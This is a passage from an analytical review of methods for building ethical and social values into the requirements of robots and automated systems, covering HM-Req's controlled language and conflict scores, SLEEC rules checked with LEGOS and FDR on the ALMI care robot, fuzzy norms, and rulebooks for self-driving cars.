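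Pfister and colleagues argue that stakeholders must prioritise their values to resolve such conflicts, and they point to the criteria in IEEE 7000 as a basis. In the example, safety takes priority. The resulting requirement is that whenever a user enters a dangerous area, the system "shall always notify the user by audiovisual notifications". Pfister and colleagues explain that "always" means a worker can neither opt out of position tracking nor disable the warnings.

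Read literally, the requirement calls only for a warning. An anonymous scanner with a siren and a flashing light could meet it without tracking any named person. A system that stored every worker's movements for ten years would also meet it, provided it gave the warning. A tester who checked only this sentence would pass both systems. Neither the worker's concern about consent nor the manager's concern about accountability remains in the text, and only the trace links would preserve them. The researchers do expect the requirement to prompt further discussion of limits on tracking, such as how often to take measurements, and the team would then repeat the earlier steps.

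The conflict may also be less serious than the two tactics suggest. In the lecture slides, Van de Poel argues that the specifications usually conflict rather than the values themselves, so a team should try specifying the values differently before ranking them. The system has to detect a body near a robot to keep workers safe, but it needs names only for accountability. If the factory treats privacy as secrecy and uses anonymous scanners, workers get their warnings and the question of opting out mostly goes away. If the manager still needs names after an accident, the system could store them encrypted and require both a safety officer and a workers' representative to unlock them.

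Van de Poel also warns that respecification cannot solve every conflict and can weaken a value too far. For instance, the factory could define privacy as consent and count a signature on the employment contract as consent. The requirements would no longer conflict, but the worker would be no better off.

The framework's steps repeat until all affected stakeholders agree on the requirements. They can agree for different reasons. A worker may accept the anonymous scanner for privacy, and a manager may accept it because it is cheap. But Van de Poel cautions that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of powerful stakeholders and neglect everyone else's. This is a serious concern in a factory, where one side employs the other. The example does not test the negotiation, because the researchers wrote the personas, values and outcome themselves to illustrate the method.

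### A controlled language for monitoring people

*HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) develops part of this process into working software. Workers and managers can easily discuss requirements written in ordinary English, but the wording is often ambiguous. Formal languages are precise, but few people can read them. *HM-Req* therefore uses a controlled natural language, which is English with a limited set of verbs and a fixed sentence structure.

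The team first goes through the existing requirements by hand and picks out those that involve continuously collecting and processing data about people's activities. An engineer then rewrites each one in the controlled language. The factory requirement has these parts:

| Part | Factory example |
|---|---|
| Condition | While a shop-floor worker is working in dangerous areas |
| Who must act | The system shall |
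| Action | track the worker's location |
| Means | with a GPS sensor |
| Relevant stakeholders | Shop-floor worker, manager, product owner |

The product owner represents the company's interest in keeping workers safe. An engineer must name the stakeholders to complete the sentence. This may be the language's most useful feature, because an ordinary requirement can describe tracking without mentioning anyone who might object to it. But the engineer still chooses whom to name, and this list leaves out the "others" from the 2025 example, who work nearby without access to the robot area.

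The grammar also accepts free text inside quotation marks, such as "working in dangerous areas", so two engineers could still disagree about which areas count as dangerous. One person who tried the language wanted to remove free text altogether. The researchers prefer to keep some, but agree that the grammar currently allows too much.

To build the grammar, they collected 1,596 requirements from five public datasets, covering systems from smart homes for elderly people to health-care reporting. They marked 117 of these as requirements for monitoring people and used 92 to develop the language, which has 87 verbs. They then tried to express other requirements in the language.

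| Test set | Requirements | Fully expressible | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original five datasets | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Datasets not used to build the language | 84 | 66 | 15 | 3 |
| Drone system | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |

The researchers report that the language captured about 96% of the 84 new requirements, but that figure includes 15 it captured only partly. Many of the partial cases are harmless, such as having to write "pedestrians" as free text, but others change what the system does. The language could not express periods of time such as "during the night", so a requirement to count a user's steps during the day became one to track them every day. The reworded requirement would allow the system to keep tracking after bedtime. People often want to negotiate when monitoring stops, and the researchers plan to add expressions for periods of time to the grammar.

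The researchers tested the language on Dronology, a system developed at the University of Notre Dame for planning and flying drone missions. They wanted to show that the language works for a real cyber-physical system. None of Dronology's 99 published requirements was explicitly about monitoring people, so they asked a language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to draft 20 that were. Two experts who knew the system accepted 10 drafts, accepted another 4 after minor edits and rejected 6. The researchers then wrote 6 replacements with an expert's help.

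This is weaker evidence than the test on 84 requirements, because no drone project wrote these sentences for its own use. The prompt also included the sentence template that the controlled language is partly based on, so the drafts should have been easy to express, but the language fully captured only 13 of the 20. The 84 requirements provide little evidence about physical machines, but that evidence is less artificial. The language fully captured 7 of 11 requirements from a connected-vehicle project in New York and both requirements from an automated insulin pump.

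All three tests measure whether an engineer can write a requirement in the language, but not whether naming stakeholders and values leads to a better requirement.

A survey of 17 people offers some evidence that HM-Req is useful. Eight were researchers, and the rest were engineers or worked as both. Each tried to rewrite two requirements, then looked at HM-Req's dashboard, which displays value conflicts. All 17 thought the language at least slightly likely to be useful, and 16 thought the dashboard quite or extremely likely to make conflicts easier to detect. But several made mistakes in the language, such as typing free text where it required a verb.

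The researchers call these results indicative because the group was so small. The respondents were also a friendly audience, since the researchers had invited people working on cyber-physical systems, requirements or value-based engineering and encouraged them to forward the survey to interested colleagues. The survey covered people who write requirements but left out the people such systems track, and nobody used the dashboard in a real dispute. Even a crude tool might help, though, since one expert interviewed said that their own projects had never formally analysed how new features might create ethical conflicts or privacy problems.

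### The conflict score

Once a requirement is in the controlled language, each stakeholder chooses one of Schwartz's single values for it and adds a sentence explaining why. In the factory, the worker chooses freedom (part of self-direction) and explains, "I do not want to be identified while being tracked." The manager wants to find out who is accountable after an accident and so chooses authority (part of power). The product owner chooses health (part of security).

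HM-Req then calculates a conflict score for each pair of stakeholders. Schwartz's analysis gives every value a position on a flat map. If two values lie at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the distance between them is

√((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²),

which is the length of a straight line across the map. The software scales all such distances to run from 0, for no conflict, to 1, for the maximum. The worker and the manager score 0.55, which is among the highest quarter of possible scores. The manager and the product owner score about 0.27, which suggests a lower chance of conflict.

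The dashboard shades each requirement red according to the average score of its pairs, so a team with hundreds of requirements can quickly decide which to discuss first. The researchers call the score a "naïve baseline" and say that teams should use it to prioritise conflicts for negotiation, not to resolve them automatically. They add that a requirement with a high score may still be acceptable, and that a low score is not evidence that people agree.

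These warnings are worth taking seriously because distances on Schwartz's map reflect a general pattern in what people care about. Two values lie close together when people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly, so someone who cares most about freedom will probably disagree fairly often with someone who cares most about authority. But the map contains no information about robots, tracking devices or what these two people want from this particular system.

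The score therefore doesn't depend on the requirement's content. If the team replaced the GPS sensor with an anonymous scanner, the system would never identify the worker. This would resolve the worker's stated objection, but the score would stay at 0.55 unless someone chose a different number. It would also stay at 0.55 if the team published everyone's movements on a screen in the canteen.

People can also conflict over the same value. If a safety officer and a shift supervisor both choose authority because each wants to control the location records, their conflict score is 0. Authority is an especially difficult case because one person's gain may be the other's loss. The theory behind the map explains why it is hard for one person to pursue two opposed values at once, and the conflict score extends that idea to two people who each pursue one of them. Those two people may not conflict if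 the system lets them both have what they want.

The result also depends heavily on how someone labels a wish. In the 2025 framework, Pfister and colleagues placed both the worker's wish to withdraw consent and the manager's wish for accountability under self-enhancement, the group of values that includes power and achievement. In HM-Req, the worker's wish not to be identified counts as freedom, in the opposing half of the debate about authority. The worker's two wishes differ, but they are similar enough that a team could easily give them the same label. Under the 2025 labels, the worker and the manager would probably have scored much lower, even though neither of their wishes had changed.

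Averaging adds another problem, much like the one in the heating controller. Suppose the list of stakeholders includes one worker who chooses freedom and four managers in different roles who all choose authority. Of the ten pairs, the four that include the worker score 0.55 and the six pairs of managers score 0, so the average is 0.22. The requirement now looks far less contentious than it did with one manager, although the worker is outnumbered four to one. The dashboard's detailed view shows each pair separately, so a team can avoid this mistake by looking at the highest score rather than the shade of red.

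*Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) warns that encoding values in a fixed classification or a single metric can oversimplify ethical considerations, and HM-Req uses both. The HM-Req researchers lacked Schwartz's underlying data, so they relied on distances between points on the map, which they say makes the scores imprecise. They call for studies in real projects to establish whether the score detects conflicts. A simple study would compare the scores with the disputes that workers and managers raise when they read the requirements.

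Until then, each stakeholder's one-sentence explanation of their choice is probably more useful than the number. The worker objects to being identified and the manager wants names after an accident, which together suggest the encrypted records as a solution. People who tried the dashboard suggested improvements, such as recording why a team accepted a conflict and comparing values across requirements. Comparing across requirements matters for privacy because one requirement may collect locations for safety while another, harmless on its own, produces weekly productivity reports.

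An alternative is to look for conflicts between requirements. Silva Junior and colleagues turn their value goals into rules precise enough for software to check, and demonstrate the approach on a network of medical sensors worn on the body. In the factory, one rule might let workers switch off tracking while another requires the system to identify everyone who enters the robot area. These rules conflict when a worker who has opted out enters the area, whichever values the stakeholders chose. Software can find the conflict before the system is built, but only if both rules have been written down.

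## Writing values as rules with exceptions

SLEEC rules express social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms as requirements that software can check for conflicts. Each rule has the form "when this happens, do that, unless an exception applies". *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes these rules from a robot's overall objectives. For example, a care robot's objective might be to dress someone, and the rules limit how it may do so.

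### From principle to rule

Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, using the example of a robot that helps a person dress at home. The robot has cameras, moving arms, speech recognition and a link to the home automation system, which lets it open and close the curtains.

Stakeholders, including users, carers, lawyers and engineers, first choose the principles that matter in this setting, such as autonomy, privacy and avoiding harm. A robot cannot detect autonomy, so they pick a proxy for it, such as following the user's instructions or getting the user's assent. They then match the proxy with something the robot can do. If the robot can recognise speech, for example, they can write a first rule that it opens the curtains when the user tells it to.

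A system's capabilities can also make new principles relevant, as a camera does with privacy. Sometimes a rule needs a capability that nobody can build or afford. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) accept that the project may then be cancelled, and they consider this a good outcome.

Next, the stakeholders look for principles that the first rule could violate. Open curtains could expose someone who is half dressed, so they add an exception: if the user is undressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But a refusal could badly upset the user, so they add a second exception: if the user is highly distressed, the robot opens the curtains even if they are undressed. The team records how each change affects each principle. Keeping the curtains closed helps privacy but harms autonomy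 and psychological health, and opening them for a distressed person does the reverse.

At each step, someone has to decide which principle matters more. Townsend and colleagues leave the stakeholders to judge this in context, and they accept that some disagreements will remain. A rule can also leave out better options. This one lets the robot only open the curtains or refuse, whereas a human carer would probably hand the person a dressing gown.

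### Triggers, deadlines and defeaters

Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a computer language for these rules, which they developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. It distinguishes events, which happen at an instant, from measures, which the robot can read whenever it needs them. A smoke alarm going off is an event, and the room temperature is a measure. A rule looks like this:

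```
when EVENT and CONDITION
then RESPONSE within TIME
unless CONDITION then OTHER RESPONSE
```

Only the event and the response are compulsory. The "unless" part is the defeater, and a rule can have several. In this language the curtain rule would look roughly like this:

```
when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtains
unless userUndressed then RefuseAndExplain
unless userHighlyDistressed then OpenCurtains
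```

If more than one defeater applies, the outermost one decides, here the last in the list. If the person is undressed and calm, only the first defeater applies, so the robot refuses to open the curtains. If the person is undressed and highly distressed, both apply, so the robot opens them.

If the deciding defeater has no response of its own, the rule lapses. Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone that must sound an alarm when its camera starts. If someone is nearby, it must fly home instead, because a loud alarm near a person is antisocial. If the air is hotter than 35 °C, the rule lapses, because the researchers take the heat as a sign of fire, which matters more than a bystander's privacy. On a very hot afternoon, the drone could therefore film people without warning even if there was no fire.

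A rule can also forbid an event, but only for a limited time, so that one trigger can't disable the event for good. A rule can also use "otherwise" to set a fallback for a missed deadline. For example, the drone must sound its alarm within 2 seconds, otherwise it must go home.

### The ALMI robot

Calinescu and colleagues apply the language to ALMI, a prototype care robot with wheels and an arm. It helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments cook pasta, and can call emergency support. The project defined these uses with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. The article gives three sample rules.

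| Rule | Trigger | Response | Defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | It is mealtime | Tell the user within 10 minutes | If the user is occupied, remind them later |
| R2 | The smoke alarm sounds | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | A person is on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, do not call for 4 minutes |

R3 uses assent as a proxy for autonomy, so that people who fall can refuse an ambulance. It can conflict with R2, although each rule looks reasonable alone. Suppose a person falls at minute 0 and refuses help. R3 then forbids a call until minute 4. If the smoke alarm sounds at minute *t*, R2 requires a call between *t* and *t* + 2. If *t* is 2 or less, that whole period falls within the ban, and the system cannot obey both rules.

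| Alarm sounds at minute | R2 requires a call between minutes | Time left for it under a 4-minute ban | Time left under a 1-minute ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 2 | None | After 1, up to 2 |
| 1 | 1 and 3 | None | After 1, up to 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | None | 2 to 4 |
| 3 | 3 and 5 | After 4, up to 5 | 3 to 5 |

Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to 1 minute, which always leaves at least a minute for the call. (Their prose gives the original ban as 3 minutes, but their table of rules gives 4, and the figures above follow the table.)

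The shorter ban removes this clash but has two drawbacks. If the alarm sounds just as the person falls, the robot still has to wait a minute before calling. When there is no fire, the ban protects a person who refuses help for only 1 minute instead of 4. Giving R2 priority over R3 would avoid both problems. In Calinescu and colleagues' description of the finished robot's safeguards, a smoke alarm does override the ban, but the rules themselves do not include this priority. Rulebooks, which arrange rules in order of priority, would make it explicit.

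R3 also fails when the person is unconscious and cannot assent. The robot treats silence as refusal and may not make a call for 4 minutes, just when a call is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues therefore change the defeater so that it applies only if the person is responsive and does not assent. The robot then needs a new ability to detect responsiveness. It might ask "Are you okay?" and use trained perception software to check for a response. If the software mistakes a groan for an answer, the ban on calling applies again.

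With both repairs, the rule works as follows.

| Person on the floor | What the repaired rule requires |
|---|---|
| Responsive and assents | Call within 4 minutes |
| Responsive and does not assent | Do not call for 1 minute |
| Unresponsive | Call within 4 minutes |

If the person refused, the repaired rule requires nothing more of the robot once the minute is over, because the defeater's response replaces the original one and removes the duty to call within 4 minutes. The robot obeys the rule whether it calls an ambulance after 61 seconds, over the person's protests, or goes back to the pasta and never calls.

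The person might also refuse at first and faint half a minute later. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) gives the language a formal meaning in which the robot checks a rule's conditions at the moment of the trigger. Fainting later therefore changes nothing unless the robot registers a new fall. Another rule could require a call whenever a fallen person stops responding, and another could make the robot ask again after the minute. The stakeholders would then have to decide how many times a person must refuse before the robot leaves them alone. This is hard to decide when users may have dementia and may not understand what they are refusing.

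### Checking the rules before building the robot

Researchers check SLEEC rules with two kinds of software. The first is FDR, a model checker that explores the possible sequences of events. The rules are translated into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation in which an event called "tock" marks each unit of time. FDR then compares the rules in pairs and reports conflicts, where no robot could always obey both rules, and redundancies, where obeying one rule always means obeying the other. It detects the clash between R2 and R3. *Toolkit for Specification, Validation and Verification* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and Burholt, 2024) presents software that supports these steps.

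Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP partly because they could also use it to check a robot's design against the rules. Calinescu and colleagues describe a version of ALMI whose engineers had inadvertently let it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker found a sequence of events that breaks R3. The robot tells the user it is mealtime and starts fetching ingredients, and then the user falls. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients and two more to confirm the user's assent and make the call, for a total of 5 minutes when R3 allows 4. None of the robot's individual actions is wrong, so an engineer testing them one at a time could easily miss the delay.

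The check covers a model of the robot, and the language assumes that a measure's value is always immediately available. On a real robot, developers have to build software that determines whether a person lying on the floor has assented. If that software is wrong, the robot can do the wrong thing while following the rule exactly.

The second kind of software, a satisfiability checker called LEGOS, checks all the rules together. Feng and colleagues use it to search for possible histories, which are sequences of events with their times and measures.

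| Fault | What the software searches for | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| A rule can never apply without breaking some rule | A history that triggers the rule and obeys every rule | There is none |
| A rule is redundant | A history that breaks this rule and obeys all the others | There is none |
| The rules are over-restrictive | A history that obeys every rule and achieves a stated purpose | There is none |
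| The rules are insufficient | A history that obeys every rule and includes a stated harm | There is one |

For example, suppose one rule makes a robot call support within 10 minutes of a fall, and another makes it leave the person within 15 minutes of calling. The robot must then leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If its purpose includes staying until at least 30 minutes after the fall, no sequence of events can satisfy both the rules and the purpose, so the rules are over-restrictive.

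Calinescu and colleagues classify the problem of the unconscious person in the same way. They write that there is no possible history in which the robot calls for help when a person is unresponsive on the floor. This is slightly too strong, because the original ban ends after 4 minutes and the robot could then call without breaking a rule. The software would find the fault only if someone had included a deadline in the purpose, such as calling within 4 minutes.

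LEGOS also checks for "situational conflicts", in which the robot has broken no rule so far but can no longer avoid breaking one. By this definition, the repaired ALMI rules still contain a conflict. Suppose the smoke alarm sounds at minute 0, the robot delays its call, and at minute 1.5 the person falls and refuses help. The new ban lasts until minute 2.5, but R2 required a call by minute 2. A robot that calls as soon as it detects smoke avoids this conflict, but R2 does not require it to call that quickly. Feng and colleagues' method detects only some situational conflicts, so finding none does not prove that there are none.

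Silva Junior and colleagues, who automatically translate stakeholders' goals into SLEEC rules, found a similar conflict in their network of medical sensors. A patient reduces their consent from full to partial monitoring while the system is tracking their vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the system to stop tracking, and another requires it to continue a task it has started. The researchers also argue that rules alone leave stakeholders' intentions implicit, so an engineer who shortens ALMI's ban from 4 minutes to 1 cannot tell from the rule why anyone chose 4.

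### Can lawyers and ethicists use the results?

Lawyers and ethicists write many of these rules, so they need to understand what the software finds. The model checker reports a conflict as a string of event names and tocks, which means little to most people. LEGOS gives its results in terms of the rules, but people struggled with its early version too. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) reports that they had to guess what was wrong when they mistyped a name or forgot to define an event. The early version also listed every measure at every moment, even those unrelated to the conflict. For a conflict in the ALMI rules, the new version shows 3 measures instead of 15. A philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer tried both versions on different sets of rules, and all four resolved problems faster with the new one, partly because of autocomplete.

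*Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) describes a tool that uses a language model to explain each conflict in ordinary English and suggest two solutions. Two small groups with expertise in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes per set to repair rules with deliberate faults. With the language model, both groups fixed all four faulty rules, one in 12.5 minutes and the other in the full 25. Without it, each group fixed two faulty rules in a different set before time ran out.

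These results are encouraging, but they come from only two groups and measure whether the conflict disappears. The language model can suggest removing a rule as a solution. Deleting R3's defeater, for example, would resolve the conflict with R2 but also remove the person's right to refuse an ambulance. A fair test would also measure whether the stakeholders still endorse the repaired rules a week later.

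### Faults in nine sets of rules

Feng and colleagues ran the largest published test. A group that included an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist and several engineers wrote 233 rules for nine systems, reviewed them by hand, and then checked them with LEGOS. The table shows the faults that the group accepted as genuine.

| System | Rules | Defeaters | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictions | Insufficiencies |
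|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI care robot | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forest-protection drone | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Car that gives way to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| Body sensor network | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Dressing robot | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Factory cobot | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Hospital triage system | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Checker for data-processing contracts | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
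| Driver-attention system | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 233 | 111 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 |

The faults add up to 68, although the article's abstract gives 62. The software took less than a minute for each system. The conflicts would have been hard to find by hand, because each depended on the values of only two or three measures out of 20 to 33. The driver-attention system's rules were so strict that it could not achieve two of its main purposes.

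The number of conflicts did not rise with the number of defeaters. The dressing robot had 39 defeaters and 1 conflict, while the driver-attention system had 3 defeaters and 8 conflicts. This would be expected if defeaters resolve conflicts, but nine systems at different stages of development are too few to show that they do.

More than half of the faults were insufficiencies, meaning that the rules permitted something the stakeholders considered harmful. Every set of rules had at least one insufficiency. The software also reported six supposed harms that the group dismissed after discussion. Some were hard to judge, such as patients being able to disconnect the sensors that track their health. The software could not settle whether this was harmful, but it prompted the group to discuss it. Most repairs (60%) added a rule.

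The people who wrote and checked the rules also co-wrote the article, although they did not develop the software. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a controlled comparison for future work. The test is good evidence that careful experts miss faults that software can find, but it does not show how the systems behave with the repaired rules.

### Conditions that are true to a degree

An exception such as "unless the user is undressed" is either true or false, but people can be partly dressed or somewhat distressed. Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, address this with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree from 0 to 1. They also replace "unless" with "if, then, else", because they consider chains of "unless" logically ambiguous. The stakeholders who worked with Getir Yaman and colleagues had strongly preferred "unless", which they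 found easier to read.

For clothing, the user gives each type of garment a score. In the example, a T-shirt scores 0.4, trousers 0.5, a nightgown 0.8, a dress 1 and socks 0.1. The robot adds the scores and counts the user as dressed if the total reaches a threshold the user has set, here 0.8. A T-shirt and trousers are enough, with a total of 0.9, but a sock and a hat are not.

This lets people define "dressed" for themselves, which helps in a home where customs differ, but the details need more work. To avoid counting socks twice when someone wears two pairs, the published procedure adds only scores that differ from one another. A user who gave both shirts and trousers 0.5 would therefore count as undressed while wearing both.

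Distress is more complicated. The robot considers the user's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, and works out how well each reading fits labels such as "medium" or "high". Fuzzy rules then connect these labels to a level of distress. For example, if an old person's blood pressure, heart rate and temperature are all high, distress is high. Each rule gets a weight *w*, which is the degree to which its worst-fitting condition holds. The robot then takes a weighted average:

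distress = sum of (*w* × level) ÷ sum of *w*,

where the level is 0.2 for low distress, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for high. If the user is undressed, the robot opens the curtains on request only if the result is above 0.6.

Assadi and Inverardi give 0.635 as an example result but omit the arithmetic. They interpret it as high distress because, they say, the "high" rules dominate above 0.6. Their formula doesn't quite support this. If only the "medium" and "high" rules apply, they have equal weight at 0.65, and a result of 0.635 means that "medium" has 55% of the weight and "high" has 45% (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.635). In that case, the robot would expose an undressed person based on readings that fit "medium" better than "high".

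The method also needs many more decisions than the original defeater. Four readings with three labels each give 81 combinations, and someone has to choose one of three levels of distress for each. The article's figure of up to 243 fuzzy rules includes all three levels for every combination. Someone also has to decide where "high" begins. In the example, a 40-year-old's heart rate counts as fully high only above 180 beats a minute. That is the maximum for that age by a common rule of thumb (220 minus age), so a person could be terrified and never reach it.

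The robot still either opens the curtains or leaves them closed. It refuses a user who scores 0.59 and opens the curtains for one who scores 0.61, so the sharp boundary has only moved from the word "distressed" to a number. Engineers can adjust a number more easily and test different values. But the article works through a single example and reports no trial with a robot or a user, so it offers no evidence that the scores match how distressed people are.

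### Cases that nobody foresaw

The main objection to rules with exceptions is that the exceptions never end. Townsend and colleagues give a rule that the robot should close the curtains when dressing someone, unless the person is on the third floor or above. That exception needs its own exception if there is a tower block across the street. The rule about opening the curtains needs another for night-time, when the robot can safely open them if the lights are off.

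Townsend and colleagues accept the objection. They cite Alan Turing, who argued in 1950 that no set of rules can cover what a person should do in every conceivable situation, and the philosopher John Horty, who doubts that anyone could write a rule with all its exceptions. They recommend adding defeaters until another round would not increase anyone's confidence in the rule. This test is weak because people who all overlook the same case will feel confident. Calinescu and colleagues still list a formal stopping criterion as an open problem.

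LEGOS can find unexpected histories in which the robot obeys every rule and still causes harm, but only if someone has already described that kind of harm. R3 as first written did not allow for the unconscious person on the floor, though the case is not an unusual one.

Human carers manage without a complete list of exceptions because they can recognise that a situation is unusual. A robot that only checks its listed conditions cannot, which weakens any defence of the method that compares the robot to carers. In an unforeseen situation, the robot applies the usual response if a listed trigger occurs, however unsuitable that response is, and if no trigger occurs, no rule applies and the robot continues its task.

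A better defence is that people can read the rules and correct them. After a bad outcome, engineers can identify the rule responsible, ask the stakeholders what should have happened, and add a defeater. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows that the rules have a precise logical form that standard reasoning software on robot platforms can process, so engineers can correct them without retraining the robot. However, this approach relies on learning from mistakes, which is acceptable when the mistake is an open curtain but much harder to accept when someone has been lying unconscious on the floor.

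Where mistakes can be that serious, the designers also need to decide what the robot should do when its rules do not fit the situation. For ALMI, the obvious choice is to contact a person whenever the robot is unsure. The stakeholders would have to agree on whom it may contact, perhaps a relative or neighbour rather than the emergency services, because some people do not want the robot to call for help, which is why R3 exists.

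## Ranking and weighting values in the controller

ALMI's smoke-alarm rule and its ban on calling for help conflicted because nobody had ranked one above the other. Designers can settle such conflicts by ranking the concerns or by giving each one a weight, so that a large gain on one can make up for a small loss on another. Both methods work best with a measure of how badly the machine breaks a rule, which SLEEC rules do not provide. For example, a car that has to leave its lane to avoid a child might do so by ten centimetres or by two metres, and its controller needs to distinguish between the two.

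*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving car company nuTonomy scores violations of its rules. Each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a number, which is 0 if the car complies fully and rises as the violation gets worse. Suppose the speed limit is 45 km/h. If the number is 1 whenever the car exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, slowing down after breaking the limit doesn't lower the number. If the number is the time spent above the limit, the car will slow down as soon as it can, but 46 km/h counts the same as 90. Multiplying the time by the excess speed makes the number higher for faster driving.

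One proposal for collisions with people is to measure the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible. This is only a proxy for harm, because an impact that bruises a healthy adult could kill a frail one. The method does not rule out any outcome completely, because the car must still choose the least bad option when all of them are terrible.

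### A car behind a stopped van

In a hypothetical example, a car on a two-lane road comes up behind a stopped delivery van. It can wait for the van to leave, cross the centre line to pass with plenty of room, or squeeze past within its own lane. The designers represent safety by how many metres the car falls short of a safe clearance, legality by how many metres it drives over the centre line, and mobility by how many seconds it loses.

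In a weighted objective, the controller multiplies each measure by a weight, adds up the results and picks the option with the lowest score:

score = *a* × clearance shortfall + *b* × metres over the line + *c* × seconds of delay.

| Option | Clearance shortfall (m) | Over the line (m) | Delay (s) | Score with weights 50, 1 and 0.5 | Score with weights 50, 5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
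| Cross the line | 0 | 12 | 5 | **14.5** | 70 |
| Squeeze past | 0.6 | 0 | 8 | 34 | **46** |

With the first set of weights the car crosses the line, and with the second it squeezes past the van, although the weight on clearance is 50 in both. The designers of the second set only wanted to give the law and punctuality more weight, but their car drives 60 cm too close to a van whose driver may be about to open the door. To prevent this, they would have to raise the weight on clearance above 90.

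The weights determine how much delay the controller will accept for more clearance. In the first set, a metre of clearance is worth 100 seconds of delay, and in the second it is worth only 25. With any finite weight on safety, a long enough delay will outweigh it. Suppose oncoming traffic makes it impossible to cross the line. With the first weights, the car will squeeze past if the predicted wait is more than 68 seconds. Multiplying the weight on clearance by ten raises that limit to about ten minutes.

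*A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) also uses an overtaking scenario, based on real driving, and finds the same kind of tension between obeying regulations, efficiency and comfort. It adds a separate layer that evaluates the paths an existing planner proposes, which makes the trade-offs easier to see. Someone still has to decide which trade-off is acceptable.

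### Putting the rules in order

A rulebook replaces the weights with priorities. In the simplest kind, the priorities are lexicographic, which means the controller compares options on the most important rule first and uses the next rule only to break ties. If the order is clearance, line, delay, the controller rejects squeezing past because it falls 0.6 m short on clearance. Waiting and crossing tie on clearance, so the controller compares them on the line rule and chooses waiting without considering delay.

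Designers don't have to rank every pair of rules. Censi and colleagues require only a pre-order, a ranking that may contain ties and gaps. It has to be consistent, so if A ranks at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A ranks at least as high as C. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), for example, avoiding collisions outranks using the turn signals correctly, but the safety of property and the safety of animals may be unranked relative to each other.

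Under a pre-order, the controller treats option *x* as at least as good as option *y* if, for every rule on which *x* does worse, there is a higher-priority rule on which *x* does better. Suppose the designers rank clearance above both the line and the delay, but don't rank those two against each other. Waiting beats squeezing past because its better clearance takes priority over its longer delay. Crossing also beats squeezing past, because its better clearance takes priority over its worse result on the line. But waiting and crossing tie on clearance, and crossing does worse on the line while waiting does worse on delay. The controller can therefore rule out squeezing past but cannot rank the other two.

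Censi and colleagues see such gaps as an advantage, because manufacturers can decide details that don't matter to whoever writes the rulebook. That is reasonable for details, but in the van example people may care a great deal about whether cars cross the line and disagree about it. The car still has to do something, so nuTonomy's developers filled the gaps until they had a complete order. If a regulator leaves a gap because the public is divided, an engineer therefore ends up making the decision.

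Censi and colleagues limit what the engineer can change. They prove that three operations preserve all of a rulebook's existing strict preferences between outcomes: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, and adding a new rule below all the others. A national authority could publish a short rulebook, and a manufacturer could extend it in these ways without reversing any of the authority's strict preferences. Adding a rule anywhere else might reverse some of them.

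Rulebooks still use weights when developers merge rules of equal rank. In one of nuTonomy's tests, a car has to change lanes near a junction, and the developers add two penalties together, one for changing lanes late and one for turning sharply, with the second multiplied by a constant. Changing the constant changes the car's path. Because these weights apply only within a rank, a more comfortable ride can never outweigh a collision.

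### The car that waits forever

The 40-second delay in the van example is an estimate, and if the van has broken down, the delay could be an hour. A car with strict priorities will still wait, because no delay can outweigh crossing the line by even a centimetre. With the first set of weights, the car would cross once the expected wait exceeded 29 seconds. Strict priorities prevent the car from trading safety for time, even when nearly every driver would consider the trade sensible.

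In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues (2021) ranked eight rules for a simulated car, but the ranking did not capture what they wanted from it. The car approached a parked vehicle from which a pedestrian had just stepped out, and stopped behind it. Stopping broke only the lowest-ranked rule, a minimum speed, so it was the best available result under their ranking. The researchers commented that this result might not be desirable. They then relaxed the rules on lane keeping and comfort as well, and got a path around the vehicle.

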